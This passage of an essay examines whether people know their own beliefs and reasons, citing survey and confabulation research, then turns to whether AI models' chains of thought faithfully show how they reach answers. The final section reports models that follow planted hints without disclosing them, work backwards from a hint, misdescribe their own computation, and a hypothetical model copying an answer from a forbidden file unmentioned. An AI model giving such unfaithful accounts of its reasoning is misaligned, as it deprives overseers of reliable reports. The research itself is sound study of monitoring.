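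Transparency also helps explain Moore's paradox. In 1942 G. E. Moore observed that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Yet the sentence could be true, since people do forget trips to the cinema, and anyone else could say the same of Moore without absurdity. If Moore considers whether he went in order to decide whether he believes it, then whatever leads him to say that he went will also lead him to say that he believes it. For the same reason, Juliet would sound absurd if she called one of her own beliefs false.

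It is still odd that you can find out whether you believe there will be a war by thinking about governments that have never heard of you. *The Puzzle of Transparency* considers the suggestion that the question of whether there will be a war is really about how you are disposed to respond to your evidence. You could then find out by going over the evidence and seeing how you respond, but you would still need some way of knowing what your response was.

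### Inferring the belief from the fact

Alex Byrne thinks the method is a good inference. It follows the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p", as in "it's raining, so I believe that it's raining". I can apply the rule to a fact only after concluding that it is a fact. If concluding that something is so means coming to believe it, the rule can never give me a false belief about what I believe. The reasoning looks terrible because many things are true that I don't believe, but I couldn't apply the rule to those. If I mistake a lawn sprinkler for rain, I am wrong about the weather but still right that I believe it's raining.

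Many philosophers describe self-knowledge as "privileged" and "peculiar". Winokur (2022) explains in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* that it is privileged because it is more secure than other people's knowledge of our attitudes, and peculiar because we get it in a way that works only for ourselves. Byrne's rule would account for both. I can very safely conclude from the rain that I believe it is raining, but I would be foolish to conclude from the rain alone that Mrs Smith believes it too.

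The weak point is the assumption that concluding something means believing it. Juliet concludes that the races are equally intelligent whenever she considers the question, but Schwitzgebel describes her judgement as differing from her belief. Brie Gertler generalises the objection in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, arguing that the judgement someone reaches by considering a question may not match the belief she already had. Even if it does, she would have to look inward to know that the judgement came from that belief.

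Suppose you ask a friend whether she believes that Lisbon is further south than New York, and she has never thought about it. She pictures a map, works it out and says yes. She may believe it now, but her answer doesn't show that she believed it before you asked. Similarly, many people who answer a survey on an obscure subject can form their opinions only when they are asked.

Peacocke raises the separate difficulty that thinking about the world may give you something to believe, but doesn't explain how you know that your attitude to it is *belief*. In one of her examples, the thought "my son will never be good at math" pops into a parent's head, and the parent wonders whether it was a real belief or only a possibility that came to mind. Fred Dretske concluded from this gap that we have special access to what we think, but learn *that* we think it by observation, as we do with other people.

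Peacocke answers that we can control which attitude we take. Someone who sets out to judge whether her son is good at maths knows that she is judging, just as someone who deliberately waves knows that she is waving. This seems right for deliberate reflection, but it doesn't help with the thought that popped into the parent's head, because the parent didn't set out to have it.

### Interpreting ourselves

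Peter Carruthers thinks that we learn what we believe by interpreting ourselves. On his theory, people use a single faculty to work out what anyone believes. When I apply it to myself, I have more evidence than when I apply it to you, because I can use my inner speech, mental images and feelings as well as my behaviour. But it gives me no direct access to my beliefs. If the words "the shops will be shut" run through my head, I have to interpret them much as I would if a friend had said them aloud. I do this so quickly that it feels like simply knowing what I think.

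The puzzled parent fits this theory well. Carruthers also cites experiments in which people seem to misread themselves just as an onlooker might. In 1980 Gary Wells and Richard Petty asked students to test headphones by nodding or shaking their heads while they listened to a recorded message. Those who had nodded said they agreed with the message more than those who had shaken their heads. They may have taken their nodding as a sign of agreement, or the nodding may have made them more favourable to the message, in which case their reports were accurate. It is hard to tell which without a separate measure of what they believed.

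Evans observed that people who are asked whether they believe there will be a third world war think about the war and don't review their own past remarks. This may seem to count against Carruthers, but he can reply that thinking about the war brings a sentence to mind, such as "it won't come to that", which they then interpret. So he and Byrne would expect much the same answers in ordinary cases. They disagree more about someone whose inner speech and behaviour are misleading. Carruthers would expect these to mislead her, as they would anyone else.

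### Three conditions for a reliable report

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing Your Own Beliefs*, thinks that being disposed to say "I believe it" is one of the dispositions that make up a belief. It usually occurs with the others, but because it is only one of them, it can separate from the rest.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have a simpler picture, which *Knowing Your Own Beliefs* describes. They imagine that the mind stores its beliefs in a "belief box", and that a monitoring mechanism scans the box and produces further beliefs of the form "I believe that p". A scanner like this should presumably work about as well for one belief as for another. Schwitzgebel thinks that several mechanisms are involved, which may cooperate or compete, and that how well people know their beliefs depends on the belief. He expects self-reports to be reliable when three conditions hold:

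- The belief is *normatively neutral*, so that it doesn't matter to the person's view of herself whether she has it.
- It has a straightforward connection with behaviour.
- It shows itself mainly in what the person explicitly says or judges.

A professor's report of when she believes her class starts is trustworthy by these standards, especially because she has no reason to be proud or ashamed of that belief. Juliet's report that she believes in racial equality is much less trustworthy, because she would hate to find that she lacked the belief, no single action follows from it, and it should show as much in her expectations of students as in her arguments.

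Schwitzgebel adds that people may be unsure even what they are judging to be true at the moment, such as when they like the sound of a nearly empty phrase or do not find their own words quite convincing. Someone who says at a funeral that everything happens for a reason might find it hard to say what she has just affirmed.

### Self-deception

A father's belief that his son has stopped drinking is far from neutral. The father with the whisky bottle sincerely says he believes it, but philosophers disagree about whether he does.

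If deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else, the father must know that his son still drinks and also get himself to believe that he doesn't. That is hard to imagine, because a plan to fool oneself should fail as soon as one knows about it. Robert Audi avoids the problem by holding that a self-deceived person unconsciously believes the truth and sincerely says the opposite without believing it. On this view, the father is wrong when he says he believes his son has stopped drinking.

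Alfred Mele thinks that no such split is necessary. The father wants his son to be sober, so he dwells on the good evenings and finds excuses for the bad ones until he believes that his son is sober. On this view, the father reports his belief correctly, though the belief itself may be false. Mele has to explain why the father still marks the level on the bottle, and can say that people sometimes check things they believe because they are not certain of them. This seems plausible for an occasional glance at the bottle, but less so for a mark every evening.

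Evans's method does not help the father. To find out whether he believes his son has stopped drinking, he considers whether his son has stopped drinking, but his wishes distort his thinking on that question. A stranger who knew less about the son but had watched the father for a month might describe the father's beliefs more accurately.

Even anonymous reports may be unreliable. In a 1984 experiment, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in painfully cold water, then exercise, then repeat the test. Before the second test, some students heard that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard that they can bear it for less time. Most students' times changed in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, yet most denied on an anonymous questionnaire that they had tried to change them. Some may have lied, but they had little reason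 to, and many probably did not know that they had been trying.

### Cheering for a party

Political scientists have tried to measure how often people say things for effect. In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked Americans how unemployment had changed since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. The other strong Democrats may not have known, or some may have known and not wanted to give a Republican president the credit.

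Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested how far people's reports of their beliefs could be trusted by paying for correct answers. In 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, they asked national samples five questions each on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured partisan bias as the share of answers that were wrong in a way that suited the person's party, minus the share that were wrong in the opposite way. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments but measured the gap between the two parties' answers as a percentage of the whole scale.

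| Experiment | Incentive | Partisan gap without it | Partisan gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | $1 for each correct answer | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | $2 for each correct answer | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | A message asking for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate | 11.8 | 5.3 |
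| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Money for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Money for correct answers and for "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 |

The incentives cut the gaps by roughly half or more in every experiment except the first. Prior and colleagues had only a few hundred people in each group, so their separate results are uncertain. Their message asking for accuracy worked as well as paying $2 an answer, but a similar message had no significant effect in Bullock and colleagues' 2008 experiment. Prior and colleagues' 2008 figures come only from people whose questions did not mention Bush. When the questions named him, neither the money nor the message had a detectable effect.

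### What else a payment can change

Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans know, or could work out, more than they normally admit. But paying people for correct answers can change what they say without making them more honest. Someone who has no idea what the unemployment rate is may sincerely guess that it is high because the other party is in power. If she can earn $2, she may search her memory for longer or trust that shortcut less. As Evans observed, people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world, so we should expect some of them to form new beliefs when we pay them to think harder.

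Prior and colleagues count lazy guesses as well as deliberate cheering for one's party among the reasons for biased answers. They found that incentives reduced bias among people who knew more about politics but made no difference to those who knew little. Well-informed partisans may have been holding back what they knew, but the result fits equally well if incentives made people try harder to remember, since the well-informed had more to recall.

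*Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman's review of 12 articles on the subject, describes other effects of payment. Some people may give the answer they expect the researchers to consider correct. Paying for "don't know" can also make the gap between the parties look smaller, because people who would otherwise have guessed sincerely may take the money for admitting ignorance. In the group that Bullock and colleagues offered this payment, nearly half the answers were "don't know", which they counted as neutral between the parties. The unpaid group did not have that option.

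If partisans were hiding correct answers, paying them should also produce more correct answers. In Prior and colleagues' experiments, payment raised the share of correct answers only from 32.3 to 36.5 per cent. Bullock and colleagues found no increase. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes research that found a similar result when people sorted statements into facts and opinions. So some of the partisans who gave up an answer that flattered their party probably didn't know the correct one.

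*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, 2017) describes a way to catch insincere answers without paying anyone. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults just after Donald Trump's first inauguration. His press secretary had claimed the crowd was the largest ever, but photographs showed far more people at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. The researchers showed half the participants a photograph of each crowd and asked which was which. Among Trump voters, 41 per cent got it wrong, compared with 8 per cent of Clinton voters. Many of them may have been guessing, because not everyone had seen the pictures before.

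The other half saw the same two photographs and were asked only which showed more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the picture with the smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted. That difference is hard to explain by ignorance or lack of effort, so the 15 per cent seem to have denied what they could see. The other 85 per cent gave the right answer even though it didn't suit their side.

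### Rumours that people seem to believe

Results differ for political rumours. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, asked Republicans whether Obama is a Muslim and Democrats whether members of the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. He tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers, and none made people noticeably less likely to endorse the rumours.

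Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, adapted two existing methods to the claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of fraud. One group read a request to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. Another group read the same request and a statement that people sometimes choose answers they do not really believe. On a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won without fraud) to 1 (he definitely won only because of fraud), Republicans who read neither message averaged 0.404. The average was 0.005 lower among those who read only the request and 0.019 higher among those who read the longer message. Neither difference was statistically significant.

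These results could mean that people were already being honest, or that those who wanted to cheer for Trump ignored the request to stop. Graham and Yair therefore also used a *list experiment*, which hides each person's answer. Participants say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and some of the lists include the claim about fraud. If people agree with an average of 1.9 statements without the claim and 2.3 with it, about 40 per cent of them must accept the claim. Graham and Yair found no sign of insincerity with this method either.

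Graham and Yair also let people bet on the future. In November 2020 many of Trump's supporters predicted that evidence of fraud would overturn the result, and in July 2021 some predicted that it would return him to office that August. Events would settle these bets, so nobody had to guess what the researchers thought. Judging by the bets, about 80 per cent of the Republicans who made the earlier prediction were sincere, as were more than 90 per cent of those who made the later one.

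Paying people for accuracy also seems to change their answers less on questions that sharply divide the parties. Malka and Adelman describe experiments by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar that used such questions, including whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. The gaps between the parties were mostly between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. It did not reduce the gaps on questions about COVID-19. In another study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that Democrats predicted more COVID-19 cases than Republicans did, whether or not they were paid for accuracy. Location data from mobile phones also showed less social distancing in Republican counties, so in this case conduct was consistent with the reports.

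But people can sincerely report a belief they aren't sure of. Graham and Yair found that only about half of those who endorsed the claim about fraud were confident of it, and the rest thought it was probably true. They consider this an unusually high level of conviction for a false political claim. George Washington University's *Poll Respondents Lack Confidence in False Beliefs* (2022) describes Matthew Graham's finding that polls usually overestimate how firmly people believe falsehoods. Someone who ticks "probably" on a survey may be truthfully reporting her best guess without holding the outright belief that the classical definition of knowledge requires.

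An insincere answer may still be a good guide to what the person will do. Bullock and colleagues found that people's unpaid answers about the facts were strongly correlated with how they voted, and that the correlation was much weaker for paid answers. Malka and Adelman take this to mean that the unpaid answers are better evidence of the loyalties that guide people's political choices. Even if a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, the correlation with votes doesn't show that people believe their unpaid answers, because a vote can also be an expression of loyalty. A Democrat who knew in 1988 that unemployment had fallen could deny it in a survey and vote against the Republicans, and her belief might show only when her brother asked her whether it was a good time to look for a new job.

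## Do people know their own reasons?

Someone who reports her belief correctly may still be wrong about why she holds it, as Ingrid was when she cited the burglary figures instead of the black cat. If her stated reasons are not her real ones, they cannot show that her belief is justified.

In 1963 Donald Davidson drew a similar distinction for actions. Someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt in hospital. He is fond of her, and he also hopes to inherit her house. Either would be a reason to go, but he may be acting only on his hope of inheriting. Davidson held that the reason he acts on is the one that causes him to go.

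*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, by Ye, describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and both believe that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, although her evidence is no stronger.

A person may also have no reason for a belief. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, which is a bad reason. Jessie has a brain lesion that causes beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion explains those beliefs, but it is not her reason for them.

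### What makes a reason the basis of a belief

The most common accounts are causal. On these accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. On some versions, the reason need not have produced the belief, as long as it now sustains it. If Ingrid later studied the burglary figures and kept her belief because of them, the figures would become its basis. Forgotten evidence is a difficulty for these versions, because most people can't remember how they learnt that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it.

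It is hard to say which ways of causing a belief are appropriate. Alvin Plantinga imagines that he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes, which has an odd consequence. If a woman hears that the trains are on strike, infers that her brother will drive, and infers from this that he will be late, her belief that he will be late does not rest on the strike, on McCain's account.

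Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the main alternative the doxastic account. On this account, the basis of a belief depends on what seems to the person to be a good reason for it. Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is the best-known case in its favour. The lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the evidence suggests he committed at least seven. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crimes are so horrible that he badly wants to believe the murderer of all eight victims has been caught. The argument alone could never overcome this wish, so he stays convinced only because of the cards. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because it seems wrong to call the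 belief justified if the lawyer holds it solely on account of the cards.

Barry's case supports Goldman's verdict. If someone pointed out his exam results, he would surely agree that they support his belief. On the doxastic account, that agreement might be enough to make his belief as good as Anna's, even if hope were still its only cause. Ye therefore combines the two accounts. The reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person believes it supports the conclusion.

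How far an observer can trust stated reasons depends on the choice of account. When Ingrid sincerely cites the burglary figures, the doxastic account implies that she is probably right about the basis of her belief, since she takes the figures to be good evidence, but on a causal account she may be wrong. Bondy also mentions accounts that appeal to what people would say in defence of their beliefs, and on those it would be even harder for her to be mistaken.

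One way to test whether a reason sustains a belief is to take the reason away. If Ingrid learnt that the figures were a misprint and stayed just as sure, they probably weren't what sustained her belief. The test can fail when two reasons are each sufficient, because the belief can survive the loss of either one. In a related method, psychologists vary a possible influence, see whether people's answers change, and then ask people what influenced them.

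### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position, and when interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

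In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things. Students who had learnt "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of answers that the pairs were meant to prompt rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

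People also reported influences that had made no detectable difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than other students did, but 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, and checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Such explanations are often correct, because plausible causes are often the real ones.

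### What outsiders guess

If people explain themselves in this way, outsiders should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilt coffee during her interview. The women judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

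| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson propose crediting people with awareness of an influence only when their reports are more accurate than an outsider's.

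This design can show that reports are no better than outsiders' guesses, but not that both groups reached their answers in the same way. Each correlation also covers only five details and uses group averages. Without knowing how much the spilt coffee affected a particular reader, we cannot tell whether she described her own case correctly.

### Objections to the stockings study

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

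Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether position was the real influence. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and followed the rule "if the next pair is as good as the last, prefer the next". They could then truthfully deny that position as such had mattered. This is a good objection to the claim that shoppers were unaware of what influenced them, but a weaker defence of the reasons they gave, because the rule can lead them to choose a pair that is no better than the others.

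A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review suggests that the study invited people to invent reasons, since the pairs were identical and no one had a good reason to prefer any of them. Judging self-knowledge by such cases may be like judging colour vision in dim light. The commentary adds that a fairer test would need people who have a reason the experimenter already knows, which is hard to arrange.

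*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. People might be able to introspect the process without knowing what caused it. Even if that is right, it does little to help an observer who accepts a causal account of the basis of a belief, because she needs to know the causes.

### Reasons for choices people never made

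The stockings study shows a pattern across a group, but not which shoppers chose a pair because of its position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be correct. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

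Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. A generous count of suspicions voiced in later interviews raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. Among those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a trick.

Some of their explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair, which cannot have been his reason. Other explanations fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that he had liked her smile. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

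Johansson and colleagues mention the radical possibility that people usually invent their reasons, even when nobody has tricked them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an experimenter the participants had no reason to distrust gave them false evidence about their own choices, and they may have inferred from it what they must have liked. It does show that a confident, detailed explanation can be false. The researchers accept that more searching questions during the task would probably have revealed more detected swaps. Hall (2010) reports similar results for tastes and smells. Even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, participants detected no more than half of the swaps.

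### Political opinions

People may not notice that their political opinions have changed. In a 1973 study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman changed school pupils' minds about busing children to integrate schools by having a well-prepared fellow pupil argue against the rest of the group's view. Afterwards, pupils who had originally supported busing remembered having opposed it, although they knew that the researchers had their earlier answers. None said that the discussion had changed their opinion.

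The photograph trick could be adapted to a political survey. Suppose a researcher secretly changed a voter's answer about taxes from "too high" to "too low" and asked her to explain it. If she defended the changed answer, her arguments could not be her reasons for the original one. But she might have had no settled opinion before the survey, or her own arguments might persuade her as she gave them, so that reasons she had invented became the basis of a new belief.

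### When people report their reasons accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the fairer test. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is

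V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the home's score on a feature and each w is the weight that the person gives to it. Someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen will usually take a large home with a poor kitchen over a small one with a good kitchen. Earlier studies assumed that everyone chose in this way, but only about 40 per cent of these participants did. The others used shortcuts, such as considering a single feature, so the researchers fitted a suitable model to each person.

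Reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding people who used a single feature lowered these figures only slightly. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

Morris and colleagues also compared these reports with outsiders' guesses. Observers saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for more accurate guesses about the weights. Their guesses correlated less strongly with the weights than the choosers' own reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Unlike the participants in the job-applicant study, these choosers knew something about their reasons that outsiders could not work out. They could have learned it from memories of their past choices rather than from introspection, although experience with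 homes or films did not make people more accurate.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. Every feature appeared in a table, and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. The order of the homes and features was random, so the study did not test whether people could report an influence like the position of the stockings. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) has since examined whether language models can describe the processes behind their decisions.

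*Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) examines less obvious influences. In the study, 727 people did tasks that each produced one of 11 well-known biases, then reported whether and how it had affected them. Reported and actual influence had correlations of 0.3 to 0.45. People therefore had some awareness of their biases, but knew them much less accurately than the home-hunters knew their weights.

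Carlson (2023) found that people's reports of their own motives were also more accurate than observers' inferences, but that people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. Ingrid may be in a similar position if she prides herself on being sensible. She could easily say how much the burglary rate mattered if it were one of nine features in a table, but a black cat would not be in the table, and she might not want to admit that it had mattered.

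## Do AI models' written reasons show how they reached their answers?

Researchers can ask an AI language model the same question with and without a suspected influence, as often as they like. They can also change its written reasons halfway through and see whether it still gives the same answer. They can't repeat the question this way with Ingrid, because nobody can take her back to the moment before the cat crossed the street and ask her again whether the neighbourhood is dangerous.

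A language model first learns to predict text, and further training then teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 centimetres might write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, or 13, and then add the sides to get 30. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers.

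A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, whereas Ingrid cited the burglary figures a week after she had made up her mind. But coming first doesn't prove that the answer rests on the chain of thought, because something in the question may have settled the answer before the model wrote its first step.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

A chain of thought is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what produced the answer, and *plausible* if it would convince a reader. Ingrid's burglary figures were plausible but not faithful.

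An unfaithful chain of thought can still help someone who is checking a model for misconduct. Suppose a model copies the answer to a hard sum from a file it should not have opened, and its chain never mentions the file. A supervisor who sees a nine-digit answer appear without any working has good reason to investigate.

### Four requirements

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements for a faithful chain and collect cases in which models fail them:

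- *Causal relevance*: each step must make a difference to the conclusion. A model may write that the triangle's third side is 16, then use 13 in the next step and get the right perimeter without mentioning the mistake. The 16 did no work.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion must depend on the reasoning. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked an intermediate value that would lead there.
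- *Completeness*: the chain must disclose every critical cause. The model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.
- *Soundness*: the steps must meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic. On hard competition problems in mathematics, models have sometimes made nonsensical leaps and still given the correct solution.

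Claude explained its addition by giving the usual account of how such sums are done, which resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. Barez and colleagues don't expect a chain of thought to describe every internal computation, only the causes that matter.

Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. If Ingrid said that the area must be dangerous because a black cat had crossed the street, and that was her actual reason, her report would be faithful even though her reasoning was bad. An observer needs causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness to find the basis of an answer, and soundness to judge whether that basis is good.

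### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They look only at cases where the model switches to A, because the hint probably caused the switch. If the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count that reasoning as unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose whatever was in that position, and influences of this kind lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning never mentioned the order, just as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

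In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave two reasoning models questions with six kinds of hint about the answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

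In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and found much higher rates for some of them. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found a similar spread between two smaller models on graduate-level science questions.

| Study | Model | Influential hints mentioned |
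|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |

These figures don't rank the models reliably, because the studies used different questions and different ways of deciding what counts as a mention. When Young classified one set of cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

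How often models mention a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's experiments, models mentioned only 35.5 per cent of the influential hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and so gives it something to write about. When models leave out helpful hints, it is harder to tell whether a correct answer rests on good grounds, because a helpful hint can lead a model to the correct answer for the wrong reason.

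Reasoning models usually produce a long thinking text followed by a shorter answer for the user, and the two can differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched both texts for keywords suggesting a reference to the hint. Only the thinking text contained a keyword in 55.4 per cent of cases, both texts did in 32.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. In an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, used a keyword in 93 per cent of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers. The keywords included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear without any reference to a hint, so the thinking texts may acknowledge hints less often than these figures suggest. Even so, the answers alone are a poor guide to what influenced the model.

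### Altering the reasoning

The hint test can reveal what a chain of thought leaves out. Researchers test whether the steps it contains affect the answer by removing or changing them, much as one might tell Ingrid that the burglary figures were a misprint.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one problem, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its chain, it arrived at 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

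The chain of reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60 per cent on algebra problems. Larger models depended less on their chains in most tasks. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chains with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy over answering without a chain, so the benefit of a chain did not come merely from the extra computation. Rewording the chains made little difference, which suggests that the phrasing did not carry hidden information.

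Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They did this more than 21,000 times with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model.

| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
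| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison was flawed because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems but statements in the rest, so they swapped the two methods. Changing statements in the school mathematics problems led to a wrong answer in 6.5 per cent of cases, while changing numbers in the multi-step arithmetic from the hard set did so in 64.5 per cent. The difficulty of the problem seems to matter far more than the type of change.

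A model that still answers correctly after a step in its written reasoning is altered may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which requires using the reasoning. Jia and Mu used another AI model to tell these cases apart, and the share it classed as ignoring the change ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent depending on the instructions it was given. Two people who checked a sample of 500 cases classed more as ignoring the change and fewer as correcting it than the main AI judge had. The model may also have had a second way to reach the same answer, just as a person with two sufficient reasons for a belief can lose one and still hold it.

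Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without altering them. They had a model finish its reasoning many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

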